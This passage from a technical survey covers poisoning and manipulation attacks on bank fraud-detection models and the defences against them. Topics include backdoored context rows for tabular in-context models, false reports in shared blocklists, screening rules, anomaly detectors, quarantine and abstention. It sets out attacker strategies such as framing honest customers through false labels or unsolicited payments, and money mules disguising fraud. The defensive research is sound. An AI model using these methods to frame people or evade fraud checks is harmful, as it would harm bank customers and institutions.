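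Wrong labels without a pattern had much less effect. Relabelling 20% of the malicious rows as benign lowered accuracy to 98.9% for TabPFN-2.5 and 88.2% for TabICL. Choosing only genuine, correctly labelled rows near the boundary between the classes, which would be the hardest attack to catch, had no systematic effect. Nassiri and colleagues caution that other ways of choosing rows might work better. They trained XGBoost on clean data as a control, so the backdoor and the wrong labels did not affect it.

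To cause false alarms, an attacker would have to reverse the labels and use a pattern that honest customers already have, which might be a shop's merchant number. Ten context rows with that number and the label "fraud" could be enough to get the shop's customers flagged, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The number of false labels that reach the model depends on how the bank chooses its context. If it draws 1,000 fraud rows at random from 180,000, each of the attacker's 20 false labels has a 0.6% chance of selection, and most likely none is selected. If it picks the most recent cases, or those most similar to the payment it is scoring, all 20 might be included. If the bank can find the bad rows, it can delete them without retraining, so recovery should be quicker than with an ordinary model.

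### False reports in shared blocklists

A shared blocklist lets an attacker reach many firms through one false report. The best-documented test comes from network security. In *Predictive Blacklisting as an Implicit Recommendation System*, Soldo, Le and Markopoulou (2009) worked with DShield, a service that compiled lists of addresses to block from records of suspected attacks sent by about 600 networks. DShield had no control over what the networks sent.

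Soldo and colleagues added random fake reports to the data and counted how many real attackers their predicted lists still contained. With 15% fake reports, the count fell by less than 4%. This measures missed attackers, and they did not report how many innocent addresses ended up on the lists. Random errors are also much easier to tolerate than deliberate ones, since they rarely involve the same address twice.

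They reason about deliberate poisoning without testing it, and the attacker they consider wants to stay off the list. The system makes a separate list for each network, based on its own reports and on those of networks that suffered attacks from the same sources at about the same time. A network that falsely reports an address for several days affects only its own list. To spread the accusation to other networks, someone framing an innocent party would need several networks to report the same address at the same time, because the system treats such agreement as evidence.

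The lists also blocked addresses in groups of 256, so a false report about one address could block the other 255. Similarly, a fraud blocklist that included a delivery address could block everyone in an apartment building or office. South Korea's ASAP system spreads reports on a much larger scale, but there are no published tests of how it handles coordinated false reports.

### Removing suspicious records before training

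Nelson and colleagues tested a way of cleaning training data that they called Reject On Negative Impact. It trains a small spam filter with and without a given email and compares how many validation messages each version misclassifies. Each trial used 20 training messages and 50 validation messages, and they averaged five trials per email. Every dictionary attack email reduced the number of correctly accepted legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between the two values caught every attack email and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam emails.

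The focused attack defeated this defence because it harms one future message, and the validation set contains nothing like that message. A bank would have the same trouble with the headphone shop, because a random validation set of a million payments, drawn from the 90 million, would contain about two from the new-phone group.

Testing records one at a time would also miss the 20 false labels, because each one alone raises the group's rate only from 2% to 2.5%, which blocks nobody. The bank would have to test all the labels from one shop or one group of reporters together, and measure the effect on that shop's own customers. It would also need validation labels from a source the attacker hadn't reached.

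In the Milan study, Paladini and colleagues tried two versions of anomaly detection, which looks for records unlike the rest. Neither consistently reduced the thefts. The fraudulent transfers imitated the victims' habits, so they did not stand out. A false report on a real purchase is even less likely to stand out, because everything in the record except the label is genuine.

Robust fitting limits how much a few odd records can influence the model. One approach, which Paladini and colleagues attribute to Jagielski and colleagues, removes the records that the model fits worst. Suppose the current model gives a new-phone purchase a 2% chance of fraud. A "fraud" label on it has a logarithmic loss of −ln(0.02), or 3.9, compared with 0.02 for an "honest" label. Dropping high-loss records would remove all 20 false labels, but also the four real frauds, which look the same to the model. Thieves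 could then use new phones at that shop with little risk.

Engineers can also keep the model from creating separate branches for very small groups. XGBoost creates a final branch only if the sum of p(1 − p) over its records, where p is the model's current estimate for each record, reaches a minimum (1 by default). When p is 2%, this takes about 51 payments, so the 200 new-phone purchases are enough. Raising the minimum to 10 would require about 510 payments, and the 200 purchases would fall short. This protects small shops from false labels, but it would also delay the model's detection of real fraud there.

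Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the poisoned data in place and resetting the filter's thresholds to suit the new scores. The filter then never classed legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails were only 1% of the training set. A bank that raised its threshold for everyone because of one shop would similarly flag fewer honest customers but miss more fraud everywhere else.

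### Limiting and delaying what each person can teach the model

Limiting the attacker's share of the data gives some protection. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much this helps for a simple detector of attacks on websites. The detector keeps an average of recent normal requests, updates it as requests arrive, and flags any new request further from it than a fixed radius. The attacker sends requests that the detector barely accepts, which move the average towards a real attack until the detector accepts that attack too. The analysis therefore concerns missed attacks.

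If the attacker supplies a share ν of the training data, and the detector accepts all honest requests, he can move the average by at most

ν / (1 − ν)

radii in expectation, however long he continues. With 5% of the data, the limit is about 0.05 radii. In tests on real web traffic, the 20 kinds of attack needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of it. One attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2% succeeded in a simulation when the attacker had 16% and failed when he had 14%.

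The relevant share is the fraudster's share of a group of payments, so a bank isn't safe just because no fraudster supplies 5% of all its payments. At the headphone shop, the 20 false labels cover 10% of the new-phone payments and make up 20 of the 24 fraud labels on those payments. A limit on influence therefore has to apply to each shop or segment.

The bank could, for example, count at most one fraud label per cardholder per shop every three months. If the 20 false labels came from four people, only four would count, and the group's rate would be about 4%. An attacker with 20 accounts would escape the limit, but would have to open or rent them. The limit would also discard some true reports, because a thief may use the same stolen card several times at one shop. Published tests of such limits in fraud detection are hard to find.

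Delaying labels gives the bank time to correct them. It could refund a cardholder immediately but keep the disputed payment out of the training data until the shop has had a chance to show, say, that the buyer signed for the parcel. However, the model would then learn about new kinds of fraud later. The Milan study offers a little evidence that slower learning can help. An attacker who knew everything about a neural network stole €728,843 to €913,697 when it was retrained weekly, and €461,355 to €555,422 when it was retrained every two weeks. The other models showed no such difference, and all of these results concern missed fraud.

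### Stopping updates when false alarms rise

Kloft and Laskov also proposed a rule based on their detector's false positive rate. As an attacker shifts the detector's average away from normal traffic, some honest requests fall outside the radius and are flagged. If the false positive rate passes a set limit, the operator restores an earlier, safe version of the detector and temporarily stops updating it. The detector started with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and they found 0.5% a reasonable limit. They suggest storing new training data for perhaps 24 hours so that the operator can estimate the rate reliably before the detector trains on that data.

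A bank could use the same rule against label poisoning by testing each retrained model before putting it into service. However, Kloft and Laskov designed the rule for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, and they explicitly excluded attackers who want to cause false alarms. The discussion below of attackers who want to cause false alarms is therefore based on reasoning, not experiments.

An attacker could trigger the rule on purpose. If the bank in the running example stops updating its model at a false positive rate of 0.6%, he needs about 1,000 extra false alarms a day, which he might get by sending unsolicited payments to honest accounts. While updates are off, the model learns nothing about new kinds of fraud, so a gang could use a new method for longer. Restoring an old version would make this worse, because the model would also lose what it had recently learned. A higher limit is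 harder to reach but allows more false alarms before updates stop. If the bank allows a fivefold rise, as in Kloft and Laskov's numbers, the limit is 2.5%, and an attacker can cause almost 20,000 extra false alarms a day without reaching it.

False labels can also hide a rise in false alarms. In the earlier example, the bank blocked 196 honest customers at the headphone shop but would record only 137 false alarms, because it counted the 59 who didn't complain as frauds. Kloft and Laskov avoided this by measuring the rate on 500 requests they knew were harmless. A bank can come closest to this by approving a small random sample of the payments its model would block and seeing how many turn out to be fraudulent. With 6,590 flagged payments a day, a 1% sample is about 66 payments, of which about 16 would be frauds. At $180 each, those frauds would cost roughly $2,900 a day.

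Applying the rule separately to each shop would reveal an attack that barely moves the bank-wide rate, but each shop's daily counts are small. A shop with 1,000 honest payments a day averages five false alarms. If false alarms occur independently, it will have ten or more by chance on about 3% of days, or roughly once a month. Stopping updates whenever the count doubled for a day would therefore repeatedly affect shops that nobody had attacked. Waiting for several bad days in a row would prevent most of these mistakes, but a shop under attack would keep losing sales during the wait.

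## Screening incoming records for manipulation

Screening means testing a record for signs of manipulation, separately from scoring it for fraud. A bank needs it because pausing a model's updates can protect future customers but doesn't help a customer whose record has already been altered. The cheapest tests look at one column at a time, while more expensive ones require the bank to buy outside data or run a second model.

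The evidence for these tests is mostly indirect. The main experiments altered records of both classes or used data from outside finance, and none measured how many honest payments a test would catch if they had been altered to look fraudulent.

### Format and range checks

A format check tests whether a value is possible. When a dataset stores a category such as card type as a row of zeros and ones, Silva and colleagues treat a record as invalid unless the row has exactly one 1 and the rest zeros. Such checks stop crude attack software that produces impossible values.

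A test that rejects rows of zeros can also reject honest records, because the zeros may only mean that a field was missing. For example, an order placed by an AI agent might arrive without a device type. Storing "missing" as its own category avoids this problem.

A range check sets limits on each number. Some limits are obvious, such as a minimum of zero for a payment count, and others come from statistics. Zeng and colleagues tested z-score clipping, which moves any value more than three standard deviations from the average to that limit. The model then scores the record as usual. The table shows the PR-AUC of their neural network under attack (higher is better).

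| Dataset | No defence | Clipping |
|---|---|---|
| European cards | 0.598 | 0.572 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.367 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.326 |

Clipping improved none of the four results. The difference on the European card data is small compared with the variation between runs. The drop on IEEE-CIS is somewhat larger than that variation, and the drop on Sparkov is several times larger. Like FraudBench's other PR-AUC results, these don't show whether false alarms rose or fell.

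Clipping probably failed because the attack could move a number by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so altered values seldom left the permitted range. Clipping mostly changed values that were already extreme, and an extreme amount can be a useful sign of fraud.

Clipping may not help against large changes either. Suppose accounts receive money from two people a week on average, with a standard deviation of three, so the upper limit is 11. If somebody arranges for 40 strangers to pay a customer in one week, clipping reduces her count to 11. But if the highest split point for that count in the bank's trees is eight, she gets the same score with 11 as with 40.

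An unsolicited payment passes every format and range check because the bank's own software records it and all its values are possible. These checks are more useful against someone who can write directly into a feed, such as a dishonest employee at a data vendor.

### Rules that link fields

The values in a record can each be possible but contradict one another. A loan's instalment has to match its amount, interest rate and term, and a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. In payment data, the number of distinct senders can't exceed the number of incoming payments.

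Such rules catch fewer altered records when the attacker knows more about them. On the Lending Club data, Zeng and colleagues' validity checker passed about 0.1% of the records altered by an attack that ignored the rules. It passed 78% when the attack kept the instalment correct but could break other rules, and 100% when the attack followed all the rules and changed only columns a borrower controls. Square Attack, which makes random changes, also ignored the rules, but 24% of the records it altered to fool XGBoost were valid. These percentages cover honest borrowers and defaulters together.

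A cross-field rule, which checks that related fields agree, would catch someone who edited the sender count in a vendor's feed but forgot the payment count. An attacker who works through the bank's normal channels may not need to know the rules, because the bank's software recalculates the derived features, as in the attacks that Melo and colleagues simulated. For example, if strangers send a customer small sums, her payment count, sender count and total received will all agree.

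Honest records can break a screening rule when the bank updates related columns at different times. Suppose the bank refreshes the hourly payment count every minute but the daily count only at midnight. If a customer makes three payments within an hour one morning, the record may show three payments in the past hour and none in the past day. The bank should therefore test its rules on old records before using them to stop new ones.

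### Comparison with an independent source

A bank can also check a value against an outside source. It might ask a telephone company how long a customer has had her number, or read a transaction from the blockchain instead of relying on a vendor's flag. This works best with fields that the suspected party can't edit. For loans, Zeng and colleagues distinguish between a borrower's stated income, which she can misstate, and her credit bureau record, which she can't directly rewrite.

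Checking a vendor's data against a second source catches false values. If the vendor reports that a phone number is two days old and the phone company has had it on file for six years, one of them is wrong. An attacker would have to corrupt both sources in the same way to avoid a mismatch.

Confirming a record with the other bank doesn't catch real transactions that an attacker arranged. In the South Korean cases where criminals diverted a scam victim's money into a bystander's account, both banks would confirm that the transfer happened. The bystander's bank would need a different check, such as whether the account holder had dealt with the sender before.

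The sources also have to be independent. If five firms hold copies of one bank's suspicion report, their matching answers add no new evidence. Keeping the original reporter's name with each copy would let the screening bank count the report only once.

No experiment seems to have measured how well independent checks prevent induced false positives. FraudBench gives a rough idea of the possible benefit because it tested attacks with some columns frozen, and a perfect check would likewise stop an attacker from changing a column. Freezing columns almost stopped the attack on IEEE-CIS but hardly changed its success rate on Lending Club. Verification would therefore help most where the model relies heavily on columns that the bank can verify.

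Outside checks cost more than internal rules. If each lookup costs five cents, checking all of the example bank's million daily payments would cost $50,000 a day, while checking only the 6,590 it normally flags would cost about $330.

### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector learns what ordinary records look like and marks the ones that differ, so nobody has to write a rule for each kind of manipulation. An isolation forest splits the data repeatedly at random points and counts the splits needed to separate a record from the rest, which is usually a small number for odd records. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record, rebuilds it from the compressed version, and marks the records it rebuilds badly.

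Silva and colleagues altered the records themselves, so they could measure how far each one had moved from its original. A bank screening a live payment doesn't have the original record. The nearest substitute is the customer's own payment history, but a new phone or a house move can make an honest payment differ from that history as much as an altered one does.

*Picket* (Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas, 2020) describes an early method that screens both training data and live records. Its neural network hides one column at a time and predicts it from the others. For the headphones purchase, it might predict the device age from the amount, the location and the payment history. A bad prediction gives that column a high loss.

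For training data, Picket divides each column's loss by the median loss for that column and adds up the results for each record. It then removes records with unusually high or low totals. High totals suggest random or systematic errors, while low totals can indicate poisoning, because poisoned records tend to form a few clusters that the network learns quickly.

When a fifth of the training records were corrupted, Picket was the only method tested that detected them with an AUROC consistently close to 0.8 or higher. In one test on wine data, poisoning cut a logistic regression's accuracy from 73.5% to 67.5%, and filtering with Picket brought it back to 73.1%. The datasets also covered incomes, restaurants and Titanic passengers, but not fraud.

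For live records, Picket trains a separate detector for each answer the model can give. Each detector receives the record's columns and their losses, and learns from artificially corrupted examples to tell whether corruption has changed the model's answer. A bank would be most interested in the detector for the answer "fraud", which would look for records that the model calls fraud only because they were corrupted. Liu and colleagues report one result for all answers combined, which doesn't show how well the fraud detector would do on its own.

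Under medium random noise, Picket's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.76 and 0.87. However, about half the test records were probably corrupted. A simple baseline scored exactly 0.667 on the wine data, which is the score a detector gets by marking every record as corrupted when half of them are.

A detector with precision and recall of 0.86 in a test like that wrongly marks 14% of the uncorrupted records. At the same error rate, it would wrongly mark roughly 140,000 of the example bank's million daily payments.

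Techniques developed for images may not transfer well to tabular data. Liu and colleagues also tried a method called The Odds Are Odd, which adds random noise to an input and measures how the model's output changes. Its F1 score fell as low as 0.14 on the Titanic data.

An altered record passes anomaly detection if its new values often occur together. A single small transfer from a stranger is hardly unusual, even if someone later reports the sender's account. An honest payment may look much more unusual, such as when a tourist pays for a hotel on a new phone.

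### Whether the model's reasons fit its answer

An altered record can look normal among all records but unusual within the class the model assigned it to. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, therefore train a separate anomaly detector for each class on unaltered records from that class. They test each new record with the detector for the class the model chose. An honest customer's record that had been altered to look fraudulent would then be compared with real fraud cases instead of with all records.

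They apply the same idea to SHAP values, the column-by-column contributions that TreeSHAP calculates. For each column and class, they find the lowest and highest contributions in the unaltered training records. A new record is suspicious if any column's contribution falls outside that column's range for the predicted class.

The tests used tree models on three datasets: Twitter users labelled as hateful or not, intensive-care patients, and video transmissions. Itzhakev and colleagues altered equal numbers of records from both classes and assessed only those that had changed the model's answer. The results do not measure induced false positives. For the XGBoost models, the table gives the percentage of altered records with at least one unusual SHAP value, judged against either one range for all classes or a separate range for each class.

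| Data | Attack | One range | Range per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Boundary | 0.0 | 26.4 |
| Twitter | HopSkipJump | 6.6 | 67.6 |
| Intensive care | Boundary | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Intensive care | HopSkipJump | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Video | Boundary | 47.0 | 38.9 |
| Video | HopSkipJump | 21.4 | 25.2 |

(The boundary attack starts with a heavily altered record that fools the model and gradually moves it back towards the original.)

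Using a separate range for each class usually helped, sometimes a great deal, but the intensive-care results were poor either way. The fall from 47.0% to 38.9% is puzzling because a range that covers all classes is at least as wide as the range for any one class, so separate ranges should never catch fewer records. The two methods must have differed in some other way, so the exact gains may be unreliable.

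Checking the original columns and checking the SHAP values caught different attacks. On the Twitter data, an isolation forest run on the original columns caught every record altered by the boundary attack, while the SHAP check caught only 26.4% of those aimed at XGBoost. On the video data, checking the columns caught almost none of the records altered by attacks prepared on a substitute model, but one of these attacks left unusual SHAP values in 90.3% of the records that fooled a gradient-boosting model.

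The best detection rates are probably a poor guide to how well screening would catch unsolicited payments, because a stranger who sends somebody money changes only a few columns. On the Twitter data, the boundary and HopSkipJump attacks changed about 103 of the 115 columns, which makes a record easy to spot. The attacks prepared on a substitute model changed about seven, and the isolation forest caught at most about 29% of those.

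An autoencoder caught about half the Twitter records altered by the boundary attack, and Itzhakev and colleagues say all the records it caught came from the hateful class. It is unclear whether they mean the class before or after the attack. If they mean after, the autoencoder caught every harmless user whom the attack had made look hateful, which could be promising for framed customers, but if they mean before, it caught none of those users.

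A bank would also need to know how often the SHAP check marks unaltered records. If new and old records follow the same pattern, the chance that a new one falls outside the range of n old ones in a given column is at most 2/(n + 1). With 87 columns, as in the retail bank's model described earlier, the chance of at least one unusual value is at most

174 / (n + 1).

This is 8.7% for 2,000 past fraud cases and under 0.2% for 100,000. But adding cases also widens the ranges, which makes altered records more likely to pass. A single extreme case can widen a range for as long as it stays in the data.

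The check can also miss an unusual combination of reasons that are each common on their own. In the earlier example, the account's link to a reported fraud added 4.8 to the log-odds and its ten years of salary payments subtracted 1.5. Many money mules have such a link and a few may have a long salary history, so both contributions could be within the ranges for fraud even if hardly any mule has both. Running an anomaly detector on all the contributions together might catch this, but it would need enough real fraud cases to learn which combinations are normal.

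### Detecting an attack from many records

*Adversarial Attacks Detection Method for Tabular Data* (2025) reports much better figures, but for an easier task. Its detector had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on attacked and clean data) above 0.94 and missed between 2% and 10% of attacks. The experiments covered 22 public datasets, four types of model and seven kinds of attack.

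The method builds a simpler copy of the model and uses it to find past records similar to each new one. It calculates "diagnostic attributes", such as how uncertain the copy is and how often the similar records have the label the model predicted for the new one. The final detector uses summaries of these values over a whole dataset, so it can show that someone has tampered with a batch but can't identify which customers need help.

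The most useful input to the detectors was the monitored model's own balanced accuracy. A bank can't calculate this for new payments until it learns which were fraudulent, and that may take weeks. The researchers also trained detectors without it and considered the results good enough for practical use. They warn that balanced accuracy can look too favourable when altered records are rare.

They also derived a rule for single records. It signals an attack when the model is confident in its prediction (uncertainty below 0.23) but fewer than 35% of similar past records have the predicted label.

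The thresholds would need to change for fraud detection. With two classes, an uncertainty below 0.23 means a fraud probability above about 96% or below about 4%. The headphones purchase that somebody pushed just over the bank's threshold had a fraud probability of 11.8%, so its uncertainty was about 0.52 and the rule would miss it. Real frauds might also meet the condition about similar records, because most payments that resemble a fraud are honest.

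### Screening every payment or only the flagged ones

A detector can have a low error rate and still make far more mistakes than correct catches, for the same reason that fraud models do. Suppose an attacker manipulates 5,000 honest payments a day at the example bank, and the fraud model flags them all in addition to the usual 6,590, for a total of 11,590. The bank's manipulation detector catches 95% of manipulated records and wrongly marks 2% of the others.

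| | Every payment | Flagged payments only |
|---|---|---|
| Payments screened | 1,000,000 | 11,590 |
| Manipulated payments caught | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Others wrongly marked | 19,900 | 132 |
| Share of marks that are correct | 19% | 97% |

If the bank screens every payment and stops those the detector marks, it stops about 19,900 payments that nobody manipulated, nearly four times as many as the attacker altered. Screening only the payments that the fraud model flags catches just as many manipulated ones and wrongly marks about 132. This works because an alteration harms the customer only if it gets one of her payments flagged. The bank can then screen that payment, even if the altered one was an earlier payment that the model approved.

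The detector should run after the fraud model, at least for tests that need a lot of computing. Format checks need little, so they can run on every record, and they have to run first if an impossible value could crash the software.

This arrangement doesn't protect against the opposite problem, evasion, because a fraudulent transaction that the model approves never reaches the detector. *Overly Optimistic Data Patterns And Learned Adversarial Latent Features* (Zoldi and Rahman, 2022) describes a screen for evasion. The document is a patent application from FICO, which sells credit and fraud scores, so it explains a design but isn't evidence that the design works.

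Their system looks for payments with improbably low scores. It sorts past payments into groups by each feature, such as amounts between $1,000 and $1,100, and counts how often each score occurred in the group. For a new payment with score S, it calculates

L = min over all features f of P(S | f),

where P(S | f) is the share of past payments in the same group that had that score. If L is very small and the score is low, the payment may be an attempt at evasion. Zoldi and Rahman give the example of a $1,000 payment that scores 10 on a scale from 1 to 999, which might happen once in 10,000 such payments.

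A bank could look for improbably high scores in the same way, but the results would be hard to interpret. A score of 950 may be extremely rare for a ten-year-old account with regular salary payments. Such a score could mean that somebody has framed the customer or that a thief has just stolen her card.

The design also compares recent averages with longer-term ones to detect a sudden rise in one pattern across many payments. This would help against false alarms. If "many recent senders" is normally the main reason for 40 flags a day and suddenly accounts for 900, someone should investigate. But Zoldi and Rahman's system responds by blocking payments that match the pattern, which would help an attacker who wants honest customers blocked.

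### What a mark says about fraud

The 2% error rate may be too low for flagged payments, because they are unusual by definition and an anomaly detector marks unusual records. In Itzhakev and colleagues' tests, the autoencoder made more mistakes on the rarer class in all three datasets. On the Twitter data, it wrongly marked 4.99% of unaltered records in the rarer class, compared with 0.73% in the other.

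At a 20% error rate, the detector would wrongly mark 1,318 of the 6,590 unmanipulated payments, and 78% of its marks during the attack would still be correct. Even if it marked all 6,590, it would make far fewer mistakes than it does when screening every payment at a 2% error rate.

Of the 132 payments in the table that the screen wrongly marks, about 100 are ordinary false alarms, and a second look would help those customers. The other 32 are real frauds. If the bank treats a mark as proof of innocence and releases them, it loses $5,760 a day, or $180 per payment.

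During the attack, those 32 frauds are less than 1% of the 4,882 marked payments. On a day without an attack, the detector still marks about 132 payments, and 24% of them are frauds, the same share as among flagged payments in general. On such days, a mark is therefore no reason to trust the customer. For a bank that blocks payments with a fraud probability of at least 10%, releasing marked payments makes sense only if the attacker has manipulated more than about 200 payments that day. The daily number of marks is therefore important evidence for deciding whether to release them, although an attack on one small shop might barely change it.

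### Attackers who know about the screen

Of the screens in this section, researchers tested only the validity rules in FraudBench against an attack designed to get past them. When the attack followed all the rules, every altered record passed. That result was almost guaranteed, but it shows how quickly a published rule loses its value against a careful attacker.

The other results come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Liu and colleagues gave their attacker complete knowledge of the prediction model but aimed the attack only at that model. Itzhakev and colleagues ran the attacks and then used the detectors to judge the altered records. They left models with built-in defences for future work. *Adversarial Attacks Detection Method for Tabular Data* states that its tests included no attackers who adapted to the detector, and warns that such attackers might learn to keep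 a record consistent with similar ones.

To get a framed customer past a detector that compares her with real frauds, an attacker would have to make her look more like a fraudster. He could get past the minimum amounts discussed earlier by sending her a larger sum, but he would find it much harder to make her forward 96% of it within a day, as the invented money mule did. A detector that relies on the customer's own behaviour is therefore harder to fool, unless the attacker has taken over her account.

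A fraudster may find it easy to pass as an honest customer who has been framed, because he controls his own account and can ask accomplices to send him a few small, unexplained payments, which he leaves untouched. If the detector then marks his fraudulent transfer as a sign of manipulation, the bank may release it.

Suppose 400 of the 1,600 frauds that the example bank flags each day use such a disguise, and the detector marks 95% of them. It also marks 24 of the other frauds by mistake, for a total of 404. During the attack on 5,000 honest payments, these frauds would make up about 8% of all marked payments, still below the bank's 10% threshold. On a day without such an attack, they would make up about 80%, so a bank that automatically released marked payments would be approving mostly fraud.

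## Rejecting, holding and quarantining suspect records

Releasing every payment that the screen marks lets disguised fraud through, but refusing them all blocks the customers the screen was supposed to help. The usual compromise is quarantine, which means setting a record, payment or feed aside until somebody has checked it. But "quarantine" can mean any of four actions, and each burdens different people.

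### Four kinds of quarantine

| Action | Who bears the cost | What ends it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a malformed record | The customer, whose payment fails | A corrected record | The payment never happens |
| Holding a payment | The payer and the payee, who both wait | Confirmation from the customer, or a deadline | The money stays stuck unless the bank has set a default |
| Ignoring a suspect attribute or feed | Mostly the bank, which misses more fraud | A check of the source | The model keeps working with less information |
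| Keeping a record out of training | The bank and future customers, because the model learns more slowly | A confirmed label | The model never learns from the record |

A bank can combine these actions. If a stranger sends $190 to a customer who then buys headphones, the bank can let the purchase go through while it holds the $190, ignores the transfer when scoring the purchase, and keeps the transfer out of training data until the bank knows more.

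Rejecting a record makes sense when the bank cannot process it, such as a payment with no destination. It is a poor response to an impossible value in an optional field. If a data vendor reports a device age of minus three days, the bank can treat the age as missing and score the rest of the record. If the bank rejected the whole payment, anyone who can corrupt the vendor's feed could block a customer by sending impossible values, which takes less skill than finding values that raise the customer's risk score.

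Keeping records out of training can also do harm. At the headphone shop described earlier, 24 of 200 payments from new phones had fraud labels, only four of them correct. If the bank excluded all 24 until somebody checked them, the remaining 176 would all be labelled honest, and the next model could learn that payments from new phones at this shop are free of fraud. The bank would probably do better to exclude all 200, so that the model scored these payments using data on new phones elsewhere.

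### Why refusing a manipulated payment helps the attacker

Refusing a fraudulent payment stops a thief who altered it to get it approved, but refusing an honest customer's payment gives an attacker what he wanted if he altered her data to get her refused. Suppose an attacker manipulates 5,000 honest payments in a day and the screen catches 4,750 of them. If the bank refuses those 4,750 as manipulated and the other 250 as suspected fraud, it has blocked all 5,000, as many as it would have blocked without the screen.

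Research on models that may reject an input has often overlooked this drawback. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that several studies count the rejection of any altered input as a success. They give the example of CCAT, a defence tested on images of handwritten digits. It rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images and scored 75.50% on a measure that treats rejecting an altered image as correct. Yet for 99.30% of the test images, some change no larger than 0.02 was enough to make CCAT reject the image, a tiny change compared with the 0.4 the attack was allowed. The result measures forced rejections of images, which are similar to induced false positives but not the same.

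Chen and colleagues propose charging for rejection according to how much the attacker changed the input. One version of the charge is

ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)^t,

where r is the size of the change, ε is the largest change the attacker can make, and t ≥ 0 sets how quickly the charge falls. A wrong answer costs 1. With t = 1, rejecting an image altered by 0.02 out of a possible 0.4 costs 0.95, nearly as much as getting it wrong. Their own defence, designed with this cost in mind, reduced the total loss on a set of small photographs by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods.

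Lowering the penalty for rejecting more heavily altered inputs makes sense for images, because a heavily altered picture may be impossible to recognise. It fits payments less well. A customer who receives $5,000 from a stranger is just as honest as one who receives $190, and refusing her purchase does her the same harm. Setting t = 0 handles this case by penalising every rejection as much as a mistake.

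### Rescoring without the suspect attribute

If the bank doesn't trust an attribute, it can score the payment again without it. Almeida suggests either replacing the suspect value with a neutral one, which on average barely moves the score, or switching to a fallback model that never uses the attribute. Engineers can trigger either option with the same kind of emergency switch he recommends for thresholds. He gives no measured results. Unlike a stricter threshold, a neutral value works against both kinds of attacker, because it removes the altered attribute's effect whether it raised or lowered the score.

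The fallback model is usually safer than a neutral value. With a neutral value, the main model scores the customer as if they had, say, an ordinary number of recent senders, when the bank doesn't know the number. Engineers can train the fallback model on the remaining columns, so that its probabilities reflect the information the bank has. Leaving the column blank in the main model is riskier, because a missing value can raise the score, as with orders from AI agents.

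The earlier logistic regression example shows both the benefit and the danger. The bank reviews payments at a fraud probability of 20% and blocks them at 50%. The framed customer's payment starts at log-odds of −3.0. Five strangers have sent her small sums, and somebody has repeatedly failed to sign in to her account. A second account belongs to a money mule who received money from eight scam victims. To look like a framed customer himself, he also had four accomplices send him small payments. The bank's screen marks the two columns about incoming money as suspect in both accounts.

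| Contribution to log-odds | Framed customer | Money mule |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Recent senders | +1.5 | +3.6 |
| Small deposits | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Failed sign-ins | +0.9 | 0 |
| Bank's internal risk rating | 0 | +1.5 |
| **Full score** | 0.0 (50%) | 2.7 (94%) |
| **Score without senders and deposits** | −2.1 (11%) | −1.5 (18%) |

Rescoring clears the customer, but it also gets the mule approved. The accomplices' four fake payments initially raised the mule's score, but they helped him by making the whole column look unreliable. The bank then threw out the eight victims' payments along with the fake ones.

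A better method is to leave out the suspicious payments and recalculate the column from the rest. The customer's fraud probability is still 11% without the five small deposits, while the mule's probability is 71% without the four deposits from his accomplices, so the bank blocks him. The bank has to keep the raw records behind each derived feature and identify which are suspicious. This method won't work on a vendor's score that arrives as a single number.

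Ignoring a whole feed can make a model noticeably less accurate, as Kireev and colleagues found when they blanked columns of card data. A gang could therefore contaminate a feed, wait for the bank to switch it off, and commit the kind of fraud the feed used to reveal.

### When a model should decline to decide

Abstention gives the model a third answer besides "honest" and "fraud". Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, use a common version of the rule. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to answer y for record x. The model's uncertainty is

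g(x) = 1 − max over y of P(y | x),

and it decides only if g(x) is below a chosen limit τ. If τ is 0.1, the model declines whenever the fraud probability is between 10% and 90%. It would approve the headphones purchase at its original 6.2% but decline to decide after the manipulation that raised it to 11.8%.

Lowering τ reduces coverage, the share of cases the model decides, and normally also reduces the error rate among those cases. Suppose the example bank looks only at its 6,590 flagged payments, of which 1,600 are fraudulent. If it blocks them all, 76% of the blocks are mistakes. If it blocks only the 1,000 that the model is most confident about, and 900 of these are fraudulent, the error rate falls to 10%. Coverage falls to 15%, and the other 5,590 payments, about 4,890 of them honest, have to wait.

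How many payments to hold depends on how much harm a hold does. *ATRO* (2020), which combines adversarial training with a reject option, uses a formulation dating back to Chow (1957), in which a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of c, between 0 and ½. If c were 0, the model could reject everything without penalty. If c were above ½, guessing between two answers would have a lower average penalty than rejecting.

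The same reasoning works with the bank's unequal costs. Let h be the cost of holding a payment, and assume that a check during the hold always finds the truth. Holding is cheapest when h is below both average costs in the earlier threshold rule, p × c_FN for approving and (1 − p) × c_FP for refusing, which means when

h / c_FN < p < 1 − h / c_FP.

For the headphones, c_FP is $23.60 and c_FN is $200. If a hold costs $15, the bank should hold the payment when its fraud probability is between 7.5% and 36.4%. The bank therefore approves the unaltered purchase immediately and holds the manipulated one instead of refusing it. If a hold costs more than about $21, no fraud probability justifies one, and the bank should always approve or refuse the payment at once. A hold on a ticket for tonight's concert may well cost that much, because the customer will have missed the concert by the time anyone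 checks the payment.

Abstention also makes the attacker's task easier, though less rewarding. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw, 2019) describes a simple baseline that declines every input within a fixed distance of the boundary between two answers. An attacker then only has to push an honest payment into that zone, not all the way across it. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that a trade-off between ordinary performance and resistance to attack remains however the zone is chosen.

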